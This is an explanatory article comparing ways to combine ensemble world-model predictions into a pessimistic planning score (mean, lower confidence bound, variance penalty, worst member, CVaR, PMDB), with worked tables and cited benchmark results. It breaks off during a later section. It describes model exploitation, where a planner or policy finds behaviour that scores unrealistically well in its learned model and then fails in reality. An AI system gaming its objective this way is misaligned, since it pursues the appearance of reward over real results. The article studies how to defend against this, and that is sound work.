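# Combining ensemble predictions into a pessimistic planning objective

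## Why would a planner not simply trust the average prediction?

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of an environment, and often the reward, from the current state and an action. An agent can use it to plan by simulating many courses of action and carrying out the one with the best predicted result. This approach is a form of model-based reinforcement learning.

World models make mistakes, so engineers often train several for the same task. Such a group is called an ensemble, and where its members disagree, at least some must be wrong. The planner then has several predictions for each plan but needs a single score. The average is the obvious choice, and an influential early planner of this kind used it. Four other rules (the lower confidence bound, the variance penalty, the worst-member rule and conditional value at risk) are more pessimistic and lower a plan's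 score for disagreement or for its worst predictions. The case for them rests on what happens to prediction errors when a planner searches through many plans.

### Planning by search

The planner repeats a loop known as model predictive control:

1. Propose a batch of candidate plans, each a sequence of H actions. H is the horizon.
2. Roll each plan out. The model predicts the next state from the current state and the first action, then the state after that from its own prediction and the second action, and so on for H steps.
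3. Add up the predicted rewards along the rollout. The sum is the plan's predicted return.
4. Keep the highest-scoring plans, propose a new batch that resembles them, and repeat for a few rounds.
5. Carry out only the first action of the winning plan, observe the real next state, and start again from there.

Step 4 is the cross-entropy method, a search procedure that refits its sampling distribution to the best fraction of each batch. A cruder alternative, random shooting, draws all its candidates at once. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, compared the two on the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, using the true simulator instead of a learned model. Each method could try 2,500 plans per decision. The cross-entropy method split these into five rounds of 500 and earned clearly more reward.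 In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) points out the benefit of step 5, frequent replanning, which lets real observations correct the model's drift.

Instead of searching at run time, some agents use the world model beforehand to generate simulated experience and train a policy, a function that maps each state directly to an action. Most of the computation then happens during training. The same scoring rules can be used in both cases, because policy training also needs a number for how well a simulated run went. Chua and colleagues call the choice between planning and policy learning largely independent of their other design decisions. "Plan" can therefore mean either a sequence of actions or a policy.

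*World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), lists MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and TD-MPC, a method for continuous control, among current systems that use a world model to search at decision time. The Dreamer agents use one to train their policies on imagined rollouts. The survey also covers much larger models. V-JEPA 2, which Meta pre-trained on more than a million hours of video, can plan for robot arms after further training on fewer than 62 hours of robot video.

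### How search turns errors into optimism

Zidan and colleagues describe a failure that worries builders of all these systems, in which the agent finds behaviour that earns an unrealistically high reward in the model and then fails in the real environment. This is usually called model exploitation. Choosing the highest of many imperfect predictions is enough to cause it.

Suppose three plans would each earn exactly 100. The model's predictions are right on average, with random errors of about 10 in either direction, and on one occasion they are 94, 103 and 112. The planner picks the plan with the prediction of 112 and receives 100. On another occasion a different plan may have the highest prediction, but that prediction will nearly always be too high. Picking the maximum therefore makes the planner overestimate its return on average, even though the prediction for each plan is unbiased.

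*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect in decision analysis, where the "plans" are investments or projects. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces its figures for options with equal true values and independent, normally distributed errors. The highest estimate exceeds the option's true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. If ten plans are each worth 100 and the errors have a standard deviation of 10, the highest prediction is therefore 115.4 on average. The same calculation for 500 plans, a single batch in the half-cheetah test, gives a bias of about 3.04 standard deviations and an average highest prediction of about 130.

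The result still holds when the plans are unequal and the errors are not normally distributed. Ben-Haim gives a two-line proof. Let W be the plan with the highest prediction and B the plan that is actually best.

- W's prediction minus W's true return is at least W's prediction minus B's true return, because B is truly the best.
- W's prediction minus B's true return is at least B's prediction minus B's true return, because W has the highest prediction.

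If the predictions are unbiased, the last quantity averages zero, so the first averages at least zero. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) reaches the same conclusion through Jensen's inequality and relates the bias to overfitting, a model's tendency to fit chance patterns in its training data.

The bias is smaller than the simple figures suggest because real plans differ in quality and their errors are often correlated. When the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.54 standard deviations, according to *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). Their original paper gave 0.22 because of a faulty simulation, so the bias fades much more slowly than that paper indicated. If a model overrates every plan by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and the error doesn't affect which plan the search selects.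 Similar plans often share part of their error, so 500 candidates amount to fewer than 500 independent draws, and 130 is best read as an upper estimate.

An inflated prediction harms a planner only if it leads to a worse choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing between treatments after an experiment, notes that regret depends only on which option the experimenter selects, not on its estimated value. A planner that expects 115 and gets 100 loses nothing if 100 was the best available. Inflated predictions lead to worse choices when some predictions are much less reliable than others.

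Suppose one familiar plan has a true return of 100, which the model predicts exactly, and 100 unfamiliar plans each have a true return of 80. If the average predictions for the unfamiliar plans have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 20, the highest will be about 130. A planner that trusts the average prediction will therefore almost certainly choose an unfamiliar plan whose return the model has overestimated, and lose 20 points of real return.

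The cross-entropy method can make this worse because it samples each new batch of plans from around the highest-scoring plans in the previous batch. If those plans scored well because of prediction errors, the new batch falls in the same poorly modelled region.

The examples so far treat errors as random noise, which is a favourable assumption. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with a systematic error instead. The historical data cover all the options evenly, and the model fits them with arbitrarily small error. Yet the model recommends an option that earns zero, with a predicted value comparable to that of the best option available. A good fit on average leaves room for a large error in a small region, and optimisation moves the decision into that region. Splitting the sample, a standard guard against overfitting, does not remove the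 problem in this construction. Low prediction error on past data therefore does not show that the plan with the highest predicted value is sound.

### What an ensemble adds

A single model gives no direct sign of which plans it misjudges. An ensemble gives one, though an imperfect one.

To build an ensemble, engineers train K networks for the same task and make sure they are not all identical. Chua and colleagues gave each network its own bootstrap sample, a dataset of the original size drawn with replacement from the recorded transitions, so that some transitions appear several times and others are missing. In *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2023) used only random initial weights to make the networks differ.

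Training adjusts every member until its predictions match the recorded transitions, so the members make similar predictions where such transitions are plentiful. Where there are none, training does not constrain the predictions, and each member's output depends on its random starting weights and its data sample. Chua and colleagues illustrated this with 2,000 noisy points from a sine curve, leaving a wide gap in the middle of the range. Their ensemble members "agree near data, but tend to disagree far from data". Disagreement does not reveal every error, though, because all the members can make the same mistake.

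Disagreement of this sort reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world. A robot that has never driven on gravel faces epistemic uncertainty when it reaches a gravel path. After a thousand trips it may know the path well, but its wheels still slip unpredictably, and more driving won't change that. Kim and colleagues note that members' predictions converge as data accumulate, so disagreement shrinks even though the noise remains.

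In both groups' ensembles, each member predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty. Chua and colleagues found that it does not reliably indicate whether a state is unfamiliar, because away from the training data it can take any value, and in practice it sometimes collapsed to zero or exploded. They had to keep it within the range that occurred in training. A planner therefore has to use differences between the members' predictions to detect unfamiliar states.

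Epistemic uncertainty matters most for model exploitation. Random slips on gravel average out over enough rollouts, so they do not raise a plan's expected return above its true value. A wrong belief about gravel persists in every rollout, and the search can select plans that exploit it. Aleatoric uncertainty can still be harmful. Kim and colleagues argue that a robot at work should avoid highly random situations even when all ensemble members agree about them, whereas a robot gathering data should seek out only epistemic uncertainty.

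### PETS, the averaging baseline

PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), the planner of Chua and colleagues, is the natural starting point for comparing scoring rules because it uses an ensemble, with five members, without pessimism. For each candidate plan, it starts 20 simulated copies of the agent, called particles, from the current state and moves each one forward with predictions sampled from a member. There is more than one way to assign members to particles, and the choice matters for long horizons. PETS averages the reward over the particles at every step and sums these averages to score the plan. A plan for which half the particles earn 0 and half earn 20 therefore scores the same as one for which they all earn 10.

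PETS matched the final performance of PPO, a standard method that learns without a world model, in fewer than 100 trials on all four of its simulated control tasks. On the half-cheetah task, it needed 125 times less data than PPO and 8 times less than Soft Actor-Critic, another such method. The ensemble contributed to this, since ensembles of probabilistic networks beat single probabilistic networks on every task except the simplest, balancing a pole on a cart.

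Plain averaging did not ruin PETS, partly because averaging reduces model errors and partly because PETS can correct them. If five ensemble members make independent errors of equal size, the error of their average is smaller by a factor of √5, about 2.2. The highest-scoring of ten equally good plans is then overrated by 0.69 standard deviations of a single member's error, compared with 1.54 for a single model. After every trial, PETS also retrains on what happened, so if it chooses a plan because of a model error, trying that plan produces data that expose the error. An agent in offline reinforcement learning must learn from a fixed dataset and cannot correct its errors this way. Zidan and colleagues single out that setting as one where exploiting model errors is especially dangerous.

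Averaging only partly solves the problem. In the example with one familiar plan worth 100 and 100 unfamiliar plans worth 80, averaging five independent members cuts the error on each unfamiliar plan from 20 to about 9. At least one unfamiliar plan still has a higher average prediction than the familiar one about 72 per cent of the time. The members' predictions differ widely on every unfamiliar plan and not at all on the familiar one, but the average discards this information, which would prevent the mistake.

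There is still a respectable case for using the average. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse combines each estimate with a prior expectation, giving less weight to noisier estimates, and chooses the option with the highest resulting mean. A planner that did this correctly would avoid the curse. If an ensemble were a faithful sample from such a Bayesian posterior, its average would already include the right correction, and any further penalty would express only risk aversion. Ben-Haim objects that, in practice, it is unclear where the probability distributions would come from. Five neural networks that differ in their starting weights and data samples are a rough substitute for a posterior, and far from the data their average is just the average of five extrapolations. Explicit pessimism is a way to add the correction that the ensemble lacks.

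### The table of predicted returns

A small table with invented numbers is enough to compare the scoring rules. Each row is a plan, each column is an ensemble member, and each entry is the return that member predicts for that plan, averaged over that member's rollouts.

| Plan | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (familiar) | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
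| B (partly familiar) | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 8 | 12 |
| C (unfamiliar) | 9 | 7 | 8 | 30 | 11 | 13 |

Each entry averages over rollouts, which cancels most of the environment's randomness, so the spread along a row shows how much the members' predicted returns differ. A rule that works on single rollouts would need each cell to hold several returns, one per rollout.

Averaging selects plan C only because of member 4's prediction. Without it, plan C's average drops to 8.75, the lowest of the three. A search over hundreds of plans brings plans like this to the top. The choice between A and B is harder. Plan B's average is two points higher, but one member predicts only 8 for it, while no member predicts less than 9 for plan A. The pessimistic rules differ in how much weight they give to that low prediction.

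## How does each rule turn several predictions into one score?

Each rule takes a row of predicted returns and produces one number. Let R₁, …, R_K be the returns that the K members predict for a plan, m their mean and s their standard deviation. The variance, s², is the average squared distance of the predictions from m:

s² = [(R₁ − m)² + … + (R_K − m)²] / K

| Rule | Score of the plan | Setting to choose |
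|---|---|---|
| Mean | m | none |
| Lower confidence bound (LCB) | m − λs | λ, zero or more |
| Variance penalty | m − λs² | λ, zero or more |
| Worst member | the lowest of R₁, …, R_K | none |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | the average of the lowest αK predictions | α, above 0 and at most 1 |

Some software divides by K − 1 instead of K, which makes the variance a quarter larger when there are five members.

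In the earlier table of three plans, the unfamiliar plan had the highest average. With λ = 1 for the LCB, λ = 0.1 for the variance penalty and α = 0.4 for CVaR, it doesn't score highest under any of the four pessimistic rules. The partly familiar plan scores highest under the LCB, the variance penalty and CVaR. The familiar plan scores highest under the worst-member rule because its lowest prediction is 9, compared with 8 for the partly familiar plan.

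### How to compute CVaR

CVaR, which comes from finance, averages the lowest fraction α of the K members' predictions. With five members and α = 0.4, αK is 2, so the score is the average of the two lowest predictions. When αK is not a whole number, the last member in the tail counts in part. With α = 0.5, for example, αK is 2.5, so the score is the sum of the two lowest predictions and half of the third lowest, divided by 2.5. If α is 1/K or smaller, only the lowest prediction counts, and CVaR is the same as the worst-member rule. If α is 1, CVaR is the mean. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, by Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), gives the theory for distributions made up of separate scenarios or finite samples, such as an ensemble's predictions.

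The CVaR can also be calculated without sorting the predictions. For a target return w, a second formula adds up the amounts by which the predictions fall short of w, divides the sum by αK, and subtracts the result from w. The CVaR is the highest value that any w gives. With predictions of 16, 14, 12, 10 and 8 and α = 0.4, a target of 10 leaves one shortfall of 2, so the value is 10 − 2/2 = 9. Targets of 8 and 14 both give 8. The maximum is 9, the average of the two lowest predictions, 8 and 10. The best target is the value at risk, which marks the edge of the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, used this formula to calculate value at risk and optimise CVaR in a single computation.

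A planner can apply CVaR to the K member averages or to all N individual rollouts pooled together. Suppose every member predicts that a plan will return either 0 or 20 with equal probability. Each member's average is then 10, so the LCB, the variance penalty, the worst member and CVaR over member averages all give 10. CVaR over the pooled rollouts gives 0 at α = 0.4, because half of the rollouts return 0. Pooling therefore makes the score respond to aleatoric as well as epistemic uncertainty. The comparison below uses member averages so that every rule is applied to the same five numbers.

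### Four plans compared

The four plans in this table are new. Bold type marks the plan that each rule selects.

| Plan | Predictions | Mean | LCB (λ = 1) | Variance penalty (λ = 0.1) | Worst member | CVaR (α = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | **10** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 16, 14, 12, 10, 8 | 12 | 9.2 | **11.2** | 8 | 9 |
| C | 15, 15, 15, 15, 0 | 12 | 6 | 8.4 | 0 | 7.5 |
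| D | 30, 12, 12, 12, 12 | **15.6** | 8.4 | 10.4 | **12** | **12** |

For plan B, the squared distances from the mean are 16, 4, 0, 4 and 16. Their average, the variance, is 8, so the standard deviation is 2.8 and the LCB is 12 − 2.8 = 9.2. Plan D has a variance of 51.84, so its standard deviation is 7.2.

B and C have the same average, but every pessimistic rule scores C lower than B because one member predicts a return of 0 for C. The gap is widest under the worst-member rule, where C's score is that member's prediction.

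The rules differ more sharply on plan D. Four members predict a return of 12 for it, and the fifth predicts 30. The worst-member rule and CVaR both give it 12 and select it. The LCB gives it 8.4 and selects plan A instead, although every member predicts a higher return for D than for A.

### When a higher prediction lowers the score

The LCB's choice follows from the standard deviation, which counts predictions above and below the mean equally. If all five members predict 12 for a plan, its LCB is 12. Each point added to one member's prediction raises the mean by 0.2 and the standard deviation by 0.4, so with λ = 1 the score drops by 0.2. When that prediction reaches 30, the score is 8.4.

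The LCB and the variance penalty treat deviations above and below the mean alike. Reflecting plan C's predictions about their mean gives 24, 9, 9, 9 and 9, which have the same mean, 12, and the same standard deviation, 6. Both plans therefore get an LCB of 6 and a variance-penalty score of 8.4, even though every member predicts at least 9 for the reflected plan and one member predicts 0 for plan C. CVaR gives the reflected plan 9 and plan C 7.5, and the worst-member rule gives them 9 and 0.

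Mathematicians who study risk call the missing property monotonicity. Hamel (2018) states in *Monetary Measures of Risk* that if an uncertain gain X is never less than an uncertain gain Y, whatever happens, the risk of X should not be greater than the risk of Y. For an ensemble, "whatever happens" means "whichever member turns out to be right". Plan D is better than plan A in all five cases, so a monotonic rule can't score it lower.

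The LCB breaks this condition only when λ is large enough. If a prediction lies z standard deviations above the mean, raising it by a point adds 1/K to the mean and z/K to the standard deviation, so the score falls if λz is more than 1. Among K numbers, the largest possible z is √(K − 1), so the LCB is monotonic for every set of predictions only if λ is at most 1/√(K − 1). That limit is 1 for two members, 0.5 for five, 0.33 for ten and about 0.1 for a hundred. With λ = 1, any ensemble of three or more can fail as in the plan D example.

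Actuaries know the same effect from pricing insurance. The textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) compares a certain loss of 4 with a random loss that never exceeds 4 and has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of √3. It measures risk as the mean loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation. With a multiplier of √3, the random loss has a risk of 6 and ranks as worse than the certain loss, although it can never be larger. The ranking is right only for multipliers up to 1/√3 (about 0.58), which is also the limit for an ensemble of four.

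The variance penalty can fail too, because raising a prediction lowers a plan's score once that prediction exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ), which is 5 points at λ = 0.1. Plan D's highest prediction, 30, is already past that threshold. Raising it to 32 would drop D's score from 10.4 to 9.6, below plan A's. A plan with predictions of 20, 12, 12, 12 and 12 would score 12.6, higher than D, though no member predicts a higher return for it than for D. The selection of plan B over plan D is not itself an example of this failure, because one member predicts 14 for B and only 12 for D.

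CVaR and the worst-member rule cannot fail in this way. If every member predicts at least as much for one plan as for another, the first plan's lowest prediction is at least as high as the second's, and so is the sum of its two lowest predictions. A prediction of 30 enters neither score, whether it is accurate or badly wrong.

The LCB's low score for plan D can still be defended. Monotonicity is compelling when the five members cover all the possibilities, but five networks are a small sample of the models that would fit the data. A prediction of 30 beside four of 12 suggests that the plan leads somewhere unfamiliar, where the four members that agree may also be wrong. If so, the standard deviation is a sign that all five predictions are unreliable, and 12 is not a safe lower estimate. This argument supports a penalty for disagreement. It gives less support to a penalty that doubles when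 the optimistic member's excess doubles, since a prediction of 48 doesn't obviously make the other four twice as suspect as a prediction of 30 does. A designer who wants protection only from the optimistic member doesn't need the penalty, because CVaR and the worst-member rule already leave that member out.

### Scores as the lowest weighted average

Each rule can be described using an imaginary opponent who sees the predictions and assigns each ensemble member a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The plan's score is the lowest weighted average the opponent can reach. The rules differ in which weights the opponent may choose.

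| Rule | Permitted weights | Weights chosen for plan C | Weights chosen for plan D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/K for every member | 0.2 on each | 0.2 on each |
| CVaR | from 0 to 1/(αK) | 0.5 on the 0, 0.5 on one 15 | 0.5 on each of two 12s |
| Worst member | from 0 to 1 | 1 on the 0 | 1 on one 12 |
| LCB | squared distances from 1/K add up to at most λ²/K | 0.6 on the 0, 0.1 on each 15 | −0.2 on the 30, 0.3 on each 12 |

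The mean gives every prediction equal weight, so the opponent has no choice. The worst-member rule lets the opponent put all the weight on the lowest prediction. CVaR caps the weight on each prediction. When α is 0.4 and K is 5, the cap is 0.5, so the opponent must spread the weight over at least two predictions.

The LCB is a weighted average of the predictions, in which a prediction z standard deviations above the mean gets a weight of (1 − λz)/K. In plan D, the prediction of 30 is 2 standard deviations above the mean, so with λ = 1 its weight is (1 − 2)/5 = −0.2. Each prediction of 12 is half a standard deviation below the mean and gets a weight of 0.3. The weighted average is −0.2 × 30 + 4 × 0.3 × 12 = 8.4, which equals the LCB. For plan C, all the weights are positive, and the formula sensibly gives lower predictions more weight.

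The negative weight explains why monotonicity fails. If no weight can be negative, raising a prediction can never reduce any of the weighted averages, so it cannot reduce the lowest of them. With three members, the non-negative weightings form a triangle with equal weights at its centre. The opponent can choose any point in the triangle under the worst-member rule, and any point in a smaller region inside it under CVaR. Under the LCB, the opponent can choose any point in a disc around the centre, whose radius grows with λ. Once λ passes 1/√(K − 1), the disc extends beyond the sides of the triangle, where at least one weight is negative.

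Under the variance penalty, the opponent may choose any weights that add up to 1, including negative ones, but K/(4λ) times their total squared distance from 1/K is added to the plan's score. For plan D, the opponent's best weights are −0.376 on the 30 and 0.344 on each 12. The weighted average is 5.2 and the added term is also about 5.2, which gives a score of 10.4. The more the predictions spread, the further the opponent moves from equal weights, with no upper limit.

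Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have and called measures with all four coherent. In terms of plans and returns, they amount to this:

- Monotonicity: a plan that is at least as good in every case scores at least as high.
- Translation equivariance: adding 5 to every predicted return adds 5 to the score.
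- Positive homogeneity: doubling every predicted return doubles the score.
- Subadditivity of risk: two sets of returns added together score at least as much as their separate scores added together, so diversification does no harm.

Artzner and colleagues also showed that a coherent measure takes the worst average over a set of weighted scenarios, which is the opponent with non-negative weights. The mean, the worst-member rule and CVaR have all four properties, and *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) credits the proof for CVaR to Acerbi and Tasche. The LCB lacks only monotonicity, and only when λ is above the limit. The variance penalty has translation equivariance but generally none of the other three. For example, doubling all of plan B's predictions raises its score from 11.2 to 20.8 rather than 22.4.

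A mean-minus-spread rule can be monotonic if it measures spread differently. Han, Wang and Wu (2023), in *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures*, characterise the monotonic members of this family, which combine the expected value with a suitably transformed measure of deviation. A simple option is to measure only shortfalls, by squaring each prediction's distance below the mean, counting predictions above the mean as zero, averaging over all K members and taking the square root. Subtracting λ times this semideviation from the mean keeps the opponent's weights non-negative as long as λ is at most 1. At λ = 1, plan D scores 12.4 and beats plan A, while plan C scores 6.6, close to its LCB of 6.

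### What the weights have to do with model error

For CVaR, the opponent has a concrete meaning. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) showed that, for a single world model with random transitions, the CVaR of a plan's total cost equals its expected cost after an opponent has altered the transition probabilities in the most damaging way allowed. The opponent may multiply the probability of any whole trajectory by at most 1/α. The factors at successive steps multiply, so the opponent cannot apply the full factor at every step. With α = 0.25, it can make one unlucky event four times as likely, or each of two successive unlucky events twice as likely.

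Planning for a bad tail of outcomes is therefore equivalent to planning for a model whose probabilities are wrong by a limited amount. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases its training method on this equivalence. Choosing α then means judging how wrong the model's probabilities might be, which an engineer may find easier than choosing a degree of caution.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) extends the result to an agent that is unsure which model is right. The opponent can then change both the probabilities of the models and the random transitions, but the combined change cannot raise any history's probability by more than a factor of 1/α. This describes CVaR over pooled rollouts from an ensemble. For example, suppose α is 0.1 and one of five equally weighted members produces rollouts that are all worse than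 the other members'. The opponent can raise that member's probability from 1/5 to 1, which is a factor of 5. The limit is 10, so it can also double the probability of the worse half of that member's rollouts, and the score is the average of that half. Because α limits only the combined change, the planner cannot separately control pessimism about the models and pessimism about the transitions.

### Why the two penalty weights are not comparable

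The mean and standard deviation have the same unit as the return. If a robot's reward is in metres travelled, both are in metres, so the LCB's λ has no unit. The variance is in square metres, so the variance penalty's λ must be in "per metre" for the subtraction to make sense. Changing from metres to centimetres then requires a new λ for the variance penalty.

Forgetting this changes the planner's decisions. The next table shows what happens when all the predictions are multiplied or divided by 10 but the variance penalty's λ stays at 0.1.

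| Predictions | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 10 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.16 | 1.51 | D |
| As before | 10 | 11.2 | 8.4 | 10.4 | B |
| Multiplied by 10 | 100 | 40 | −240 | −362 | A |

When the rewards are small numbers, the penalty almost vanishes and the rule behaves like the mean. When they are large, the penalty outweighs the mean and the rule selects the only plan on which the members agree. If the rewards are multiplied by 10, λ has to drop to 0.01 to restore the original choice. The LCB, the worst-member rule and CVaR each make the same choice at all three scales. CVaR's α has no unit because it is a fraction of the members.

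A variance-penalty weight that worked on one task is therefore no guide to the right weight for another task with different rewards, unless the designers first put the rewards on a common scale. The same problem can arise within a single task. If an agent's typical return rises from 10 to 1,000 as it learns, and disagreement grows in proportion, the effect is the same as changing the units, and a λ chosen at the beginning may be far too strong by the end.

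The variance penalty has a theoretical basis in exponential utility, which Chow and colleagues list among the earliest approaches to risk-sensitive decisions. Exponential utility replaces each return R with e^(−θR), averages these values, and converts the average back into a return by taking the logarithm and dividing by −θ. If returns follow a normal distribution, the result is exactly m − (θ/2)s², a variance penalty with λ = θ/2. For other distributions, the two rules can differ. With θ = 0.2, which corresponds to λ = 0.1, both give plan B 11.2, but exponential utility gives plan D 13.1 while the variance penalty gives it 10.4. Exponential utility is monotonic, and the variance penalty approximates it well only when the predictions are close together relative to 1/θ.

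### Between the mean and the minimum

Exponential utility is one of several rules that give a score between the mean and the worst member's prediction and use more of the members' predictions than CVaR does. CVaR ignores every prediction outside the tail. At α = 0.4, it gives plan D a score of 12, the same as a plan for which all five members predict 12, even though D has higher predictions outside the tail.

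A weighted average of the mean and CVaR would break the tie between plan D and the uniform plan. With half the weight on each, plan D scores 13.8 and the uniform plan 12. Guo, Shao and Geng (2022) object in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* that finding the best policy for such mixed criteria is either computationally intractable or reliant on heuristics. This is a serious drawback for policy training, but it matters less for a planner that samples candidate plans, because the planner only has to score each one.

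Another rule scores each plan by its second-lowest prediction, so that one overly pessimistic member cannot determine the score. This rule is monotonic but can still be reckless. It gives plan C a score of 15 and selects it, because the score doesn't reflect how low the lowest prediction is, which for plan C is 0. Financial risk managers know this weakness from value at risk, which is also a single point of the distribution and doesn't reflect the size of the losses beyond it.

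Guo and colleagues found a way to use the second-lowest value without this blind spot, by applying it to a fresh random sample of models each time. Their method, Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief (PMDB), trains a policy offline with an ensemble of 100 networks. A simulated step works as follows:

1. The policy chooses an action in the current simulated state.
2. The algorithm draws N = 10 candidate models at random from the ensemble.
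3. For each candidate, it estimates the long-term value of the next states that the candidate predicts, using a value function that it learns alongside the policy.
4. It ranks the candidates by this value and takes the k-th lowest. The standard setting is k = 2, the second worst of the ten.
5. It samples the next state from that candidate and continues from there.

In a tenth of the rollout steps, the algorithm instead picks a random candidate in step 4, to explore more of the simulated world. It always uses the k-th lowest when it updates the value function. The algorithm selects a candidate at every step of the rollout, whereas the scores in the tables combine the members' predictions once for the whole plan.

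Drawing a new sample each time turns a hard cut-off into a smooth set of weights. Guo and colleagues prove that the procedure is equivalent to ordinary training with a reweighted ensemble. A model's weight is proportional to F^(k−1) × (1 − F)^(N−k), where F is the fraction of models more pessimistic than it. For k = 2 and N = 10, the weight peaks where F is 1/9, at roughly the eleventh-worst model out of 100. By this formula, a model at that peak counts 3.9 times as much as in a plain average, and a model in the middle of the ranking counts 0.18 times as much. The single worst model counts about 0.43 times as much, since it can be second-lowest only if the algorithm draws it at least twice.

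When applied once to the example's five predicted returns, the same selection puts weights of about 0.62, 0.33 and 0.04 on the three lowest predictions and almost none on the other two. The next table compares the resulting scores with those of the neighbouring rules.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 12 | 12 | 15.6 |
| Exponential utility (θ = 0.2) | 10 | 11.2 | 7.1 | 13.1 |
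| CVaR (α = 0.4) | 10 | 9 | 7.5 | 12 |
| Second lowest of ten random draws | 10 | 8.8 | 5.6 | 12.0 |
| Worst member | 10 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Second-lowest member | 10 | 10 | 15 | 12 |

With random draws, plan C no longer looks attractive, because the member that predicts 0 often appears twice or more among the ten. All the weights are non-negative, so monotonicity holds.

N and k set the degree of pessimism. Guo and colleagues prove that a policy's predicted value falls as N increases and rises as k increases. With N = k = 1, the algorithm uses a randomly chosen member at each step, and the method reduces to averaging over the ensemble. If N grows without limit and k grows in proportion, all the weight concentrates on a single percentile of the models.

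### How well PMDB works

Guo and colleagues tested PMDB on 18 datasets from D4RL, a public benchmark for offline reinforcement learning. The simulated robots are a half-cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. PMDB averaged 88.2, compared with 85.2 for EDAC, a strong method that uses an ensemble of value functions and no world model. MOReL, which uses a world model and ends a simulated run when disagreement becomes too large, averaged 65.1. Simply imitating the recorded behaviour averaged 49.9.

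PMDB's average was higher than EDAC's on 14 of the 18 datasets, although the researchers claim a clear improvement over earlier methods on only nine. PMDB used the same settings on every task, while EDAC's were tuned for each one, so the comparison, if anything, slightly favors EDAC. The results are weaker evidence for the selection rule itself, because PMDB also trains its value function on the recorded transitions without pessimism, keeps each new policy close to the previous one, and uses the lower of two value networks' estimates, which adds further caution. Any of these could account for part of the gain.

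The tests that vary only k or only N are more informative. These are the results on the "medium" datasets, which come from a partly trained policy:

| Setting | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 10, k = 1 (lowest of ten) | 106.2 | 82.6 | 70.7 |
| N = 10, k = 2 (standard) | 106.8 | 94.2 | 75.6 |
| N = 10, k = 3 | 90.8 | 105.1 | 77.3 |
| N = 5, k = 2 | 90.2 | 112.7 | 79.8 |
| N = 15, k = 2 | 107.3 | 92.1 | 75.4 |

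Taking the second lowest of ten predictions instead of the lowest raised the score by almost 12 points on the walker and 5 on the half-cheetah, and did not lower it on the hopper. Reducing pessimism further continued to help on the walker and half-cheetah. On the hopper, it lowered the score by about 16 points and made the results erratic, with a standard deviation across runs of 17.5 at k = 3 and 25.4 at N = 5.

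The returns in the pessimistic simulation help explain the difference. With k = 1, the walker's simulated return was 33.3 and its real return was 82.6, so the simulation was far too pessimistic. With k = 3, the hopper's simulated return was 106.6 and its real return was only 90.8. The score should have erred low but was now too high, and the policy had begun to exploit the model again. No single setting was best for all three robots, and the simulated returns alone would not have revealed the hopper's failures.

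Randomly redrawing the candidates contributed less than the choice of k. When Guo and colleagues drew ten models once and kept them throughout training, the scores fell from 106.8 to 106.2 on the hopper, from 94.2 to 90.1 on the walker and from 75.6 to 73.1 on the half-cheetah. None of these variations includes plain averaging (N = k = 1), so they show the effect of changing the amount of pessimism but not how much PMDB gains over using no pessimism.

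## Should the penalty measure disagreement about states or about returns?

The rules compared so far all start from the ensemble members' predicted returns. Many published methods instead compare the members' predictions of the next state at every step, and subtract a penalty from the reward wherever those predictions look unreliable.

In the plainest form of state penalty, the algorithm measures disagreement about the next state, multiplies it by λ and subtracts the result from that step's reward, so the total deduction grows with the horizon. With a return penalty, each ensemble member simulates the whole plan from its own predictions, and the algorithm then measures the spread of the K total returns. The LCB and the variance penalty in the earlier tables are return penalties.

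Penalizing disagreement about states suits policy training because the penalty is subtracted from the reward, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can use the result, even with single-step rollouts. Penalizing disagreement about returns requires K separate rollouts of every plan and an estimate of the rewards beyond the horizon.

### A banner and a ledge

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a hall by two routes. One passes under a banner that swings in the draught, and the other runs along a ledge. The robot's return is 10 if it arrives and −90 if it falls. Five ensemble members make these invented predictions:

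| Route | What the members disagree about | Standard deviation of that prediction | Predicted returns | Mean return | Standard deviation of returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banner | Banner's angle: 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 degrees | 28.3 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ledge | Distance from the edge: 1, 1, 1, 1, −1 cm | 0.8 | 10, 10, 10, 10, −90 | −10 | 40 |

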